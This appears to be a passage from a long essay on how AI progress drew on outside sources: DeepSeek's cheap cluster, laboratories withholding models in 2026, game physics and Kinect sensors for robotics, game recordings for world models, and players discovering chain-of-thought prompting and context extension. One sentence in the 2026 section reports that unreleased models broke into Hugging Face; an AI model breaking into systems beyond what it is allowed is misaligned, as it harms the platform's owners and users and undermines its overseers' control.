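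The cluster's design suggests that High-Flyer did not build it for large language models. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* that most popular networks in 2021 had fewer than a billion parameters and didn't need the fast links between chips in Nvidia's own servers. High-Flyer instead bought Nvidia's A100 chips as cards for standard slots. Its servers had 83% of the performance of Nvidia's at 60% of the price. The network needed 122 switches instead of 1,320, and the whole cluster cost about half as much as one built from Nvidia's servers.

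The slower connections required extra programming. In training, each GPU works on different examples, and the cluster then has to combine their corrections to the weights. High-Flyer's engineers wrote software that did this on the CPUs while the GPUs continued calculating. When large language models arrived, they added direct links between pairs of GPUs.

Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 to develop general-purpose AI. In May 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V2, a language model that cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run, about one-seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. One reason was a new version of the transformer's attention mechanism. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier words while it writes. DeepSeek compressed them, which cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies soon lowered their prices.

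On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it. A week later technology shares fell, and Fortune (2025) put the loss in the US market at more than $1 trillion.

Much of what investors reacted to was already public. By May 2023, the Chinese press had reported that High-Flyer was one of at most five Chinese companies with more than 10,000 GPUs. An and colleagues published the design of the cluster in August 2024. In December, DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, and estimated that the final training run had cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

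Specialists had also noticed DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, published in late 2024 by a newsletter on Chinese technology, called it "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The piece includes a July interview quoting praise for V2 from the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Acquaintances had regarded Liang's purchases of thousands of chips in 2021 as a quirky hobby, according to another Fortune article (2025).

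DeepSeek's total computing power remained uncertain. The company had acknowledged having 10,000 Nvidia A100s, but ChinaTalk reported that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI data company Scale AI, also said DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips, but ThePrint noted that he gave no evidence. If the high estimates were right, DeepSeek's success owed less to efficiency than many investors assumed.

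### How much the companies hid

Google and Baidu employed leading AI researchers and published a great deal, which is an obvious objection to this account, and the delays mostly support that objection.

| Case | Commercial need | Delay before outsiders knew | Delay before they had details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation models | Fluent translations | Little, as far as is known | Little, but few could repeat the work |
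| TPU | Affordable voice search | About 1 year | About 2 years |
| Transformer and BERT | Better translation and search | None | None |
| Baidu's study | Planning data and computing | Unknown, probably short | None after publication |
| Fire-Flyer 2 | Research, partly for trading | At most 2 years | About 3 years |

Companies waited longest to disclose their hardware. New methods are easier to publish because competitors still need the data and machines to benefit from them, and because publishing helps a company attract researchers. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned respect for it. Google also had a commercial reason to discuss the TPU once it wanted to rent the chips to cloud customers.

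These cases are known only because the companies eventually disclosed them. A trading firm that builds a large cluster and never starts an AI company has little reason to describe it, so nobody can say how many such clusters exist. The published record is therefore stronger evidence of limited secrecy at Google and Baidu than elsewhere.

Secrecy plausibly explains why the TPU surprised people, because even a diligent reader could not have learned about it before May 2016. It explains much less of the reaction to DeepSeek.

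### Models that laboratories held back in 2026

By 2026 the AI laboratories themselves had stronger models than the ones they sold. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed one, called Model 2, in its August risk report. The company rated it above Claude Mythos 5, its best public model at the time.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubted the models could be released safely, and some wanted to reserve future ones for internal use or stop training new ones. Safety was the main reason for withholding the models, whereas Google had kept the TPU quiet while it gained a commercial advantage from it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping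 a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Outsiders have learned about unreleased AI models mainly from what the models did. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

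For a forecaster, the size of the lead that internal models have over public ones matters more than whether internal models exist. In the faster of METR's trends, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows tenfold a year. At that rate, public results would understate the longest tasks AI can complete by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) if the best internal model were six months ahead of the best public one, and by about 1.8 if it were three months ahead. The companies have not published enough for outsiders to tell which lead is closer to the truth.

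## Game engines, motion sensors and game recordings as tools for training AI

Game companies sell their products to anyone, so AI researchers could start using them right away, whereas they had to wait for Google to disclose its chips. Laird and van Lent (2001) argued in *Human-Level AI's Killer Application* that studios would soon need characters with all the abilities of a person, and that games would give researchers a good place to develop such AI. Their prediction about studios was mostly wrong, but games have largely proved useful for AI research.

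### What Laird and van Lent expected

Laird and van Lent worked on military training before they turned to games. An exercise for four pilots can require more than twenty other aircraft, and no military facility had that many manned simulators, so they and their colleagues wrote programs to fly the other planes. The programs worked in a 1997 demonstration. But military simulations were expensive to work with, and researchers first had to learn a lot of doctrine and tactics. In a 2000 conference paper with the same title as the later article, Laird and van Lent recommended commercial games instead. A game cost $49.95 and ran reliably, and expert players were easy to find.

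They also thought the games business would want the results. "The graphics race seems to have run its course," they wrote, and studios were starting to compete on the intelligence of their characters. They expected new graphics cards to take over the drawing and leave the CPU free for AI, and they could imagine game consoles with dedicated AI processors within five years.

The race to improve graphics was far from over, and AI researchers ended up using the graphics cards themselves rather than the CPUs the cards were supposed to free up.

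Game characters, meanwhile, stayed simple. Critics praised the AI of the soldiers in *Half-Life*, a 1998 shooting game, but Prospect's *How video games wrote the future* (2025) explains that the soldiers were finite-state machines. A character of this kind is always in one of a few states, such as patrolling or retreating, and fixed rules switch it between them. To find a route, most games used a method called A*, which van Lent describes in *Game Smarts*. A* adds the length of each partial path to the estimated distance left, then extends the path with the lowest total. If one path has covered 6 meters with about 5 to go, and another has covered 3 with about 9 to go, the totals are 11 and 12, so the program extends the first.

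These methods were cheap and good enough to entertain people. Laird and van Lent had listed low computing demands and low development costs among the requirements for game AI. Their idea that AI would sell games "didn't quite work out," according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1*.

Language models trained on text eventually made it possible to create characters that could hold a conversation. *Future Research Avenues for Artificial Intelligence in Digital Gaming* (Dablander, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated village of 25 characters. A language model controlled each character and kept a written record of what that character had seen and done. The characters chatted, passed on news and coordinated their plans.

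Studios have been slow to depend on such technology. GamesBeat's *Why the gaming industry is insulated from a potential AI crash* (2026) reports that about 90% of game developers use AI at some stage, but few if any companies rely on it. It describes the industry as far behind the cutting edge. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, told GamesBeat that if AI development stopped today, it would take at least 10 years to work out how best to use what exists. He was talking about society as well as game studios, so his remark isn't evidence that studios are slower than other businesses, though NYU Tandon, his engineering school, attributes that claim to him.

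Customers are one reason for studios' caution about AI. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) describes PC gamers as stubbornly hostile to AI in games. Some hobbyists are much keener, and by August 2026 they were posting playable games made by prompting models such as Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026). Many resembled well-known shooting games. The studios' delay therefore seems to have more to do with adoption than with what AI can do.

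### Games that laboratories chose as tests

The best-known link between games and AI is a series of contests between programs and people. Most of this work was mainstream research in which AI laboratories chose the games, developed the learning methods and published the results. The game companies had usually finished their part years earlier.

DeepMind had its first success in 2013, with a network that played seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward such as points, and changes its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. According to Prospect, the network beat all earlier programs on six of the games and a human expert on three. After AlphaGo won at Go in 2016, DeepMind moved on to *StarCraft II* and *Quake III*, and OpenAI beat the world champions at *Dota 2*.

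Games suited these projects because they have clear goals and rules, and because AI programs can be compared with human players. The games industry had little to do with some of the choices. Go is thousands of years old, and nobody designed the Atari games for AI research. The industry was more involved with *StarCraft II*, whose maker, Blizzard, released software that let AI programs play the game, along with recordings of human matches.

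Prospect draws a direct link from games to AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis started out in the games industry, where he helped create *Theme Park* (1994), but his career is only weak evidence that AlphaFold needed games. DeepMind might have developed similar methods by working on other problems, although it would have had trouble finding any with as many skilled humans to compete against.

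### From game physics to robot simulation

Physics engines are a clearer case of a contribution from the games industry. A physics engine is software that calculates how objects move and collide, so that a stack of crates falls over convincingly when a player drives into it. It divides time into short steps and updates the velocity *v* and position *x* of every object:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a\,\Delta t\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+v_{t+1}\,\Delta t$$

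Here *a* is the acceleration and Δ*t* is the length of a step. At 60 steps a second, a crate dropped from rest is moving at 0.16 meters per second after one step and has fallen 2.7 millimeters. After two steps it has fallen 8.2 millimeters. The engine also checks which objects touch and calculates the forces that keep them from passing through each other. A scene with thousands of objects requires the same small calculations thousands of times, which suits a GPU.

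Researchers and engineers from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, founded a company in 2001 to sell one such engine to game developers. Ageia, a chip company, bought the company in 2004, renamed the engine PhysX and sold gamers a separate card to run it. When Nvidia took over Ageia in February 2008, more than 140 games with PhysX were on sale or in development, according to Nvidia's announcement.

Nvidia wanted PhysX to help sell graphics cards. Smalley (2008) reports in *Nvidia finalises Ageia deal, details future plans* that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, planned to run the engine on CUDA, which was already in 50 million GeForce chips. PhysX gave gamers a reason to want CUDA, and Huang hoped they would buy a second or even a third card for the physics.

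Robot researchers needed simulation because a robot that learns by reinforcement learning has to fail many times, and each failure takes time and may break something. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk in the real world, but they had to develop a method that needed only a modest number of trials.

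Simulated robots can fall over without damage, though the usual simulators ran on CPUs while the neural network ran on a GPU. At every step, the computer had to copy the robots' positions to the GPU and the network's commands back. OpenAI used almost 30,000 CPU cores to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube.

In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) at Nvidia put the whole process on one GPU. They changed the PhysX engine so that it no longer had to send its results to the CPU after every step, and so that other programs on the GPU could read and change the state of the simulation directly. The network could then receive the robots' positions and return its commands without copying data between chips.

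They report that training became 100 to 1,000 times as fast as with conventional methods. Their comparisons on particular tasks range more widely:

| Simulated task | Earlier hardware and time | Isaac Gym, one A100 GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human movements | 16 CPU cores, 30 hours | 6 minutes | 300 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand, simple network | 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs, 30 hours | About 1 hour | 30 |
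| The same, network with a memory | 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs, 17 hours | About 6 hours | 3 |

The ratios for the robot hand understate the saving, because OpenAI's earlier system used far more hardware. However, some of the improvement came from the A100, a newer and faster GPU than the ones OpenAI had used. The clearest gain was that a laboratory with one GPU could now do experiments that had previously required a datacenter.

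### A robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes

The best test of this approach came from ETH Zurich, where PhysX originated. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a network to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once on a single workstation GPU. The network learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and rough ground in under 20. Comparable projects on difficult terrain had taken 82 to 120 hours.

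All the simulated robots share one network. Between updates of its weights, each robot takes a fixed number of steps, where a step is one command to its joints and lasts a fiftieth of a second. The amount of experience behind each update is

$$B=n_{\text{robots}}\times n_{\text{steps}}=4{,}096\times24=98{,}304$$

Training took 1,500 updates, so each robot trained for only 1,500 × 24 × 0.02 = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. Together, the robots accumulated about 34 days of walking and falling.

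More robots would not have helped much. If the total experience collected between updates stays the same, doubling the number of robots halves the steps each one takes. Rudin and colleagues found that the robots learned less well when each ran for much less than half a second between updates, apparently because the network could no longer connect an action with its consequences. Using 2,048 to 4,096 robots gave the best balance of speed and quality.

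They also borrowed an idea from game design. Every robot started on an easy level, such as stairs with 5-centimeter steps. If it walked off the edge of its patch of terrain, it moved up a level, and if it covered less than half its target distance, it moved down. Robots that completed the hardest level, with 20-centimeter steps, went back to a random level. This kept the task at the right difficulty for each robot without the researchers having to adjust it.

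Rudin and colleagues then put the trained network on a real ANYmal, which walked up and down stairs and got over obstacles. In simulation the network had climbed 20-centimeter steps almost every time. The real robot was less reliable, mainly because the map it built with its laser scanner contained errors, and the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 meters per second. They published photographs and a video of the real walks but no success rate, so the drop in reliability from simulation is hard to quantify.

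The transfer also depended on work that had nothing to do with games. The researchers varied the friction of the ground, added errors to the simulated sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds, so that the network would cope with conditions that differed from its training. ANYmal's motors contain springs that were hard to model, so a second neural network predicted the force the motors would produce. A game engine doesn't need this accuracy, because a character only has to look as if it is walking.

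PhysX has since adapted to its new users, as Levinthal's theory of speciation would predict. *Isaac Lab* (2025), Nvidia's account of the successor to Isaac Gym, lists better models of motors and friction, simulated force sensors and more precise collisions for assembly work. Meanwhile, Epic Games dropped PhysX from newer versions of Unreal, one of the main game engines. *Isaac Lab* also notes that roboticists increasingly use Unreal and Unity, another game engine, for their realistic graphics, although the engines' workflows don't suit robotics very well.

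Robotics would probably have got fast parallel simulation without PhysX. In the same year as Isaac Gym, Google researchers published Brax, a simulator with no connection to games that ran on the company's TPUs. The parallel chips seem to have mattered more than any particular engine. PhysX did save Nvidia a lot of work, because game developers had already used and tested it for well over a decade.

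### The Kinect as a robot's eyes

On November 4, 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory for its Xbox 360 console that let people control games by moving their bodies. Its depth camera measured the distance to whatever appeared at each point in the picture. Robots need this information to map a place and track their position in it, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Kinect Hackers Are Changing the Future of Robotics* (2011), earlier sensors for SLAM were either expensive and bulky or cheap and inaccurate.

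In March 2010 the robotics blog Hizook (2010) had listed the alternatives:

| Depth camera | Price | Resolution | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwissRanger SR4000 | About $9,000 | 176 × 144 | 2.8 |
| CamCube 2.0 | About $12,000 | 204 × 204 | 3.5 |
| Kinect | $150 | 640 × 480 | 2,048 |

By this measure, the Kinect offered about 600 times the value of the CamCube. The comparison does not account for accuracy or speed, and the SwissRanger could take more pictures per second. People who built robots gave lower estimates. In MIT Technology Review's *Seeing Robotics with New Eyes* (2011), Garratt Gallagher, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the Kinect to a $5,000 sensor, which would make the Kinect about 33 times cheaper for the same job.

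The Kinect worked by triangulation. As *Low-Cost 3D Systems* explains, a projector covered the room with a fixed pattern of infrared light, and an infrared camera beside it photographed the pattern. Each part of the pattern appeared shifted sideways by an amount that depended on its distance, and the sensor measured the shift by comparing the photograph with a stored one. In simplified form, the distance is

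$$z=\frac{f\,b}{d}$$

where *b* is the gap between projector and camera, *d* is the shift in pixels and *f* describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Suppose *b* is 0.075 meters and *f* is 600 pixels. A wall 1 meter away then gives a shift of 45 pixels, and a wall 3 meters away gives 15. If the sensor misjudges the shift by a tenth of a pixel, the error is about 2 millimeters at 1 meter but 20 millimeters at 3 meters. *A Versatile Method for Depth Data Error Estimation in RGB-D Sensors* cites measurements that confirm this pattern, with errors growing as the square of the distance.

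The Kinect also had to recognize the player's body in the depth picture. Microsoft's researchers first tried looking up the most similar picture in a large collection, but this took half a second per picture and didn't scale (Microsoft, 2011). The main difficulty was the number of possible poses. If each quarter of the body can take 1,000 positions, the whole body can take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, but treating the quarters separately leaves only 4,000 positions to recognize. The researchers therefore trained a program to recognize individual body parts, eventually 32 of them.

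*Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from a Single Depth Image* (2011) describes the AI system that Microsoft's Kinect used to recognize body poses. The system was trained on a million pairs of computer-generated images, made from 15 body models and 300,000 poses. Each pair consisted of a depth image and a version with the body parts marked, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The trained system processed 200 images a second on consumer hardware. Microsoft paid for this research because it wanted to sell a game accessory.

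Roboticists were mainly interested in the camera. Within weeks of the release they were posting videos of robots that used it. IEEE Spectrum reported on an early project that put a Kinect on an iRobot Create, a Roomba without the vacuum cleaner. The robot then mapped its surroundings and responded to gestures. Gallagher sold a similar robot with an arm for $1,200. According to Innovation Toronto, MIT researchers also fitted Kinects to a robotic wheelchair, flying and underwater vehicles, and a humanoid robot that was learning to bake cookies.

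The Kinect's limited range and field of view made it unsuitable for self-driving cars. According to *Performance Analysis of the Microsoft Kinect Sensor*, it worked best between 0.8 and 3.5 meters and covered an angle of 57 degrees, whereas some laser scanners can detect obstacles 250 meters away. Even indoors, it offered roboticists nothing fundamentally new. Hizook noted that other sensors could have supported the same applications for at least a decade, and attributed the burst of activity to the Kinect's low price.

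Some roboticists expected depth cameras to become much cheaper. In June 2009 the blogger binarymillennium (2009) recalled in *Xbox Project Natal* that the sensor company 3DV Systems had promised to make them a hundred times cheaper through mass production. The blogger wrote that the way to do this was to sell them to everyone, not just roboticists. In March 2010 Dieter Fox, who ran an Intel research laboratory in Seattle, expected a depth camera for under $100 within the year. One did arrive within the year, at a slightly higher price than he expected.

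### What a game recording contains

Games also produce recordings of people playing. An hour of video at 20 frames a second contains 72,000 images, and for each one the player chose which buttons to press. A full recording includes those inputs, but most videos that players post online contain only the images and sound.

Researchers train different kinds of network on this material. An agent plays the game, so it has to predict the player's next input from the pictures so far. A world model predicts how the environment will look or behave after an action. In a game, it predicts the next picture from the recent pictures and the player's input. Someone can play inside the world model by pressing buttons and watching its predictions, with no ordinary game program running.

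Both need to know the inputs, and researchers have found several ways to get them:

- **Game logs.** Microsoft's Muse (2025) learned from *Bleeding Edge*, an online fighting game from a studio Microsoft owns. The company had recorded both the pictures and the controller inputs, and used more than seven years of continuous play, or over 61,000 hours.
- **On-screen controllers.** Some players show a small picture of their controller in their videos, with the pressed buttons lit up. Nvidia's NitroGen (2025) used a network to read these displays in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.
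- **A network that guesses the inputs.** OpenAI's Video PreTraining, or VPT (2022), paid people to play *Minecraft* for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. A network learned to infer the inputs from the pictures, then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video.
- **Invented inputs.** Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned from 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games without any information about buttons.

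Guessing a player's input afterwards is much easier than choosing one, because the network can use the frames before and after the input, while an agent has to decide before it sees the result. If the view swings to the left, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left. OpenAI's labeling network identified about 91% of key presses correctly, and 2,000 hours of paid play was enough to train it to label 35 times as much free video.

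One part of Genie compares two successive pictures and assigns the change between them one of eight codes. Another part predicts the second picture from the code and the earlier pictures. With eight possibilities, a code holds only three bits, far too little to describe a whole picture, so training pushes it to represent what can't be predicted from the earlier pictures. In a platform game, that is mainly the player's action. One code may come to mean "move right" and another "jump", and a person can then use the codes as buttons.

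### Playing inside a neural network

A world model uses its own predictions as input for the next ones, so small errors can build up and ruin the picture. GameNGen (2024), a Google project that imitated the 1993 shooting game *Doom*, added random noise to the earlier pictures during training so that the network learned to correct flawed input. It ran at 20 frames a second on one TPU. When people saw clips of the real game and the imitation side by side, they picked the real one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The clips lasted no more than about three seconds, however. The network's input also covered only about the last three seconds of play, so it could lose information about a room the player had left.

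GameNGen was trained on recordings of an AI agent playing *Doom* repeatedly, so the games market supplied the game but not the data. Genie and Muse relied more on recordings of human players. Later versions of Genie could generate a world from a written description, and Genie 3 (2025) kept one consistent for a few minutes.

When Google announced Project Genie on January 30, 2026, shares fell 24% at Unity, 14% at Roblox and 8% at Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto* (Premortem Games, 2026). Unity sells a conventional game engine, so investors apparently thought world models might replace such software. Premortem Games was skeptical, noting that app stores already have far more games than people want. Togelius expects neural game engines to change games within five years, according to NYU Tandon's *From Turing's chess to neural game engines*. The hobbyists of August 2026 instead had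 language models write ordinary game code, which reliably stores what is in a room.

### How far skills from games carry over

Skills learned in some games can carry over to others, which matters because a network that could play only the games it trained on would have little use outside entertainment. When Nvidia's researchers trained NitroGen further on a game it had not seen, it completed up to 52% more tasks than a network trained on that game from scratch. This figure is relative, so if the network trained from scratch completed 25% of tasks, NitroGen would complete up to 38%.

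Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), an agent that follows spoken or written instructions in three-dimensional games, completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and also improved in games it had not trained on. This improvement can't be credited to game recordings alone, because SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which had already learned from enormous amounts of text and images.

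There is less evidence for robots. In *D2E* (2025), Choi and colleagues trained a network on about 1,300 hours of people playing computer games, with the players' inputs inferred for most of it, and then trained it further on robot tasks. The network succeeded in 96.6% of trials on a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks and 83.3% on a navigation test. Because it also learned from robot data, these scores don't show how much the games contributed.

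The network that transferred successfully to ANYmal was trained on simulated robots with the same legs, joints and sensors as the real one, and it gave both the same commands. Game recordings do not match a robot this closely. A player who holds down the "forward" button never has to keep the character balanced, so a recording contains nothing about how to balance. It does contain many examples of finding a way through buildings and reacting to moving objects. If game recordings help robots, they are more likely to help with deciding where to go than with moving the legs.

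General Intuition, a company that grew out of the game-clip sharing service Medal, raised about $134 million in October 2025 to train agents that understand space and movement. Medal's users upload around two billion clips a year, mostly to show friends a good shot or a funny accident.

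## What players and role-play users discovered about language models

Players whose clips end up in training data contribute to AI without trying to, but others have contributed on purpose by working out how to get better results from a model they were using for fun.

### Why players find things that tests miss

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it published the model's scores on many standard tests. Such scores depend on the prompt, the text the model receives and continues. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who spent June 2020 getting GPT-3 to produce poems and parodies, argues that a good answer proves the model has an ability, while a bad one may only be the result of a poor prompt. One of OpenAI's tests asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did worse than chance, but other people's prompts later raised the score to over 70%. In French-to-English translation,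 a bare prompt with no examples worked better than OpenAI's prompt with ten, apparently because the model continued the examples as if they were a story.

A researcher who wants a score for a table has little reason to keep rewording the question. A player whose story has just gone wrong does, and there are many more players. If each person independently has a probability *p* of hitting on some useful trick, the chance that at least one of *N* people finds it is

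$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one person makes a given discovery, is one in 10,000. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 0.1% with ten researchers and about 99.3% with 50,000 players. The real difference is smaller, because researchers don't search at random and players copy each other.

Players also want a character to stay in character and to remember what happened two hours ago, but the standard tests of 2020 did not measure either ability.

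### A character who shows the working

*AI Dungeon* is a text adventure in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. Players could also write their own scenarios, and one early user recalled that a popular kind had a friendly, knowledgeable AI answer a person's questions. In the summer of 2020 the game offered a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. OpenAI was still choosing who could use GPT-3 directly, so for most people the game was the easiest way to use it.

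GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic. Gwern reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that in July 2020, users of *AI Dungeon* and of OpenAI's own service found that the model could solve problems it usually got wrong if they set up a conversation in which a character worked through the steps.

An invented example shows the difference. A player who wants to multiply 34 by 27 could simply enter:

> 34 × 27 =

The model has to produce the answer at once, and it will probably guess. The player could instead write:

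> Miss Hale, the village schoolteacher, picks up her chalk. "I never do these in one go," she tells the class. "To multiply 34 by 27, I start with 34 times 20, which is

The likely next word is now 680, which is much easier to get right. A teacher would then multiply 34 by 7 to get 238 and add that to 680 to get 918, so a model that plausibly continues the story does the same.

This works because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes and has no separate place to keep intermediate results. Once 680 is in the text, the model can read it like any other word. Gwern also argues that if a problem takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, it gets the whole problem right with probability *Pⁿ*. With five steps, 90% reliability per step gives about 59% overall, and 99% gives 95%. Breaking the problem into easier steps can therefore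 improve the result more than making the model several times larger. Gwern suspects that GPT-3 didn't show its working unprompted because people seldom do so in its training text.

The surviving evidence is mostly screenshots and posts. Gwern's bibliography, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, lists Twitter posts from July 17, 2020, and screenshots from the video-games section of 4chan, an anonymous message board. In one, Lilly from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo* does the arithmetic. In another, players talk to Holo, a wolf goddess from a series of Japanese novels.

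*AI Dungeon* let players ask for another answer if they disliked the first, so a posted screenshot shows that a method worked once, but not how many attempts it took. A method that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Robertson (2020), in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, documented his attempts more carefully. He used *AI Dungeon* to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two games, one that returned the first number on the list and one that kept a running total. He published the transcripts, marked where he had asked for a second answer, and reported that the model still had trouble with large sums. When a reader tried the opening question and got a muddled reply, Robertson answered that the reader might have given up too quickly, because a player can respond to a poor answer with more information.

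### First, but perhaps not influential

The standard reference for the technique is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published in January 2022, 18 months after the players' posts. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt and measured the effect on more than a thousand school mathematics problems. With Google's largest model, the share of correct answers rose from 18% to 57%. To test other explanations, they had the model write a row of dots instead of steps, or give its reasoning after the answer, and the gain more or less disappeared. The players had no comparable tests, so it was hard to know from their posts whether the steps mattered or just the extra text.

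In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak treats the delay as a warning for AI safety, because a model already in public use turned out a year and a half later to be much more capable than people had thought. Some players and enthusiasts had noticed the ability within two months, but for most of that time no one had measured it properly.

Wang Ling and colleagues had already trained neural networks in 2017 to explain their solutions to algebra problems step by step. The players seem to have been the first to find that GPT-3 could write out its steps without further training, if someone asked in the right way.

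Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* goes further, arguing in "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" (April 2026) that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" from those gamers. The dates support him on who came first, at least for prompting, but they don't show that anyone at Google learned the method from 4chan. Wei and colleagues traced their approach to the 2017 work and its successors, and Gwern writes that several groups rediscovered the technique independently. Robertson's post and Gwern's widely read page on GPT-3 were public, so some researchers may well have picked up the idea there, but public availability alone isn't evidence that they did.

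"Copying" also poorly describes how companies now make reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding puzzles, a method that became standard in 2025 (AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2025). The model learns by itself to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back when something fails. DeepSeek's R1 is an example. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics at the first attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). This training is very different from the example of the schoolteacher with a piece of chalk, though both depend on writing out the steps.

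### Fitting a longer story into the model

Another discovery came from users' frustration with forgetful characters. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, the limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. In a long role-play session, the beginning of the story soon falls outside this window.

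A hobbyist called kaiokendev was adapting LLaMA for adult role-play and wanted a longer context window. The model card for kaiokendev's *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context* describes two small code changes that provide one. The first raises the maximum length to 8,192 tokens. The second multiplies every position by 0.25, so the 8,000th token gets position 2,000.

The reason this helps lies in how LLaMA represents word order. By itself, a transformer's comparison of queries with keys takes no account of where the words stand. LLaMA therefore uses a method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that depends on the word's position *m*:

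$$\text{angle}=m\,\theta_j,\qquad\theta_j=10000^{-2j/d}$$

Here *j* numbers the pairs from zero and *d* is the length of the query, which is 128 in LLaMA. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so only the distance between the two words matters.

The first pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token, so it completes more than 300 turns within the original 2,048-token window. The last pair turns only about 14 degrees over the same window, so LLaMA was never trained on a larger angle in that pair. At a distance of 8,000 tokens, the angle would be 53 degrees, and the model's attention scores can be badly wrong. Multiplying the position by 0.25 brings the angle back to about 13 degrees.

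In general, if *L* is the original window and *L′* the new one, the method replaces each position *m* with

$$m'=m\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

Position 8,000 becomes 8,000 × 2,048/8,192 = 2,000. Most of the new positions are fractional. Position 8,001, for example, becomes 2,000.25, which works because a point can rotate by any angle.

Some training is still needed for good results. Kaiokendev used only 1,200 samples, about 400 of them longer than the original window, and none longer than about 4,000 tokens. In his own tests, the model worked up to around 6,000 tokens, and he assumed it would reach 8,000.

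### Meta's version of the same idea

Chen, Wong and two colleagues at Meta were working on the same problem and published the same formula in June 2023, in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. They acknowledge that just before release they learned of a "concurrent blogpost" by kaiokendev, and that people on Reddit and GitHub had already taken up the idea. The Meta team and kaiokendev seem to have arrived at it independently.

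Meta's researchers tested it much more thoroughly. They first tried training the model further on longer texts without interpolation, but after more than 10,000 steps its effective window had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With interpolation, 1,000 steps were enough to reach 32,768. The table gives the smallest LLaMA model's perplexity on a collection of books; lower numbers mean better predictions of the next token.

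| Version of the model | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Trained on longer texts, no interpolation | 7.21 | 7.69 | Not tested |
| Interpolated to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.95 | Not tested |
| Interpolated to 32,768 | 7.23 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

The original model fails completely beyond its window. Ordinary training removes the failure, but the model's predictions get worse with more text. Only the interpolated versions improve with more text, so they must be making some use of it. Even without further training, squeezing the positions brought the perplexity at 8,192 tokens below 20.

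Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They calculate an upper limit on the error in an attention score at a fractional position between two familiar ones. This limit is about 600 times smaller than an earlier one that also covers distances beyond the training range. Both limits describe worst cases and don't predict how well a particular model will do.

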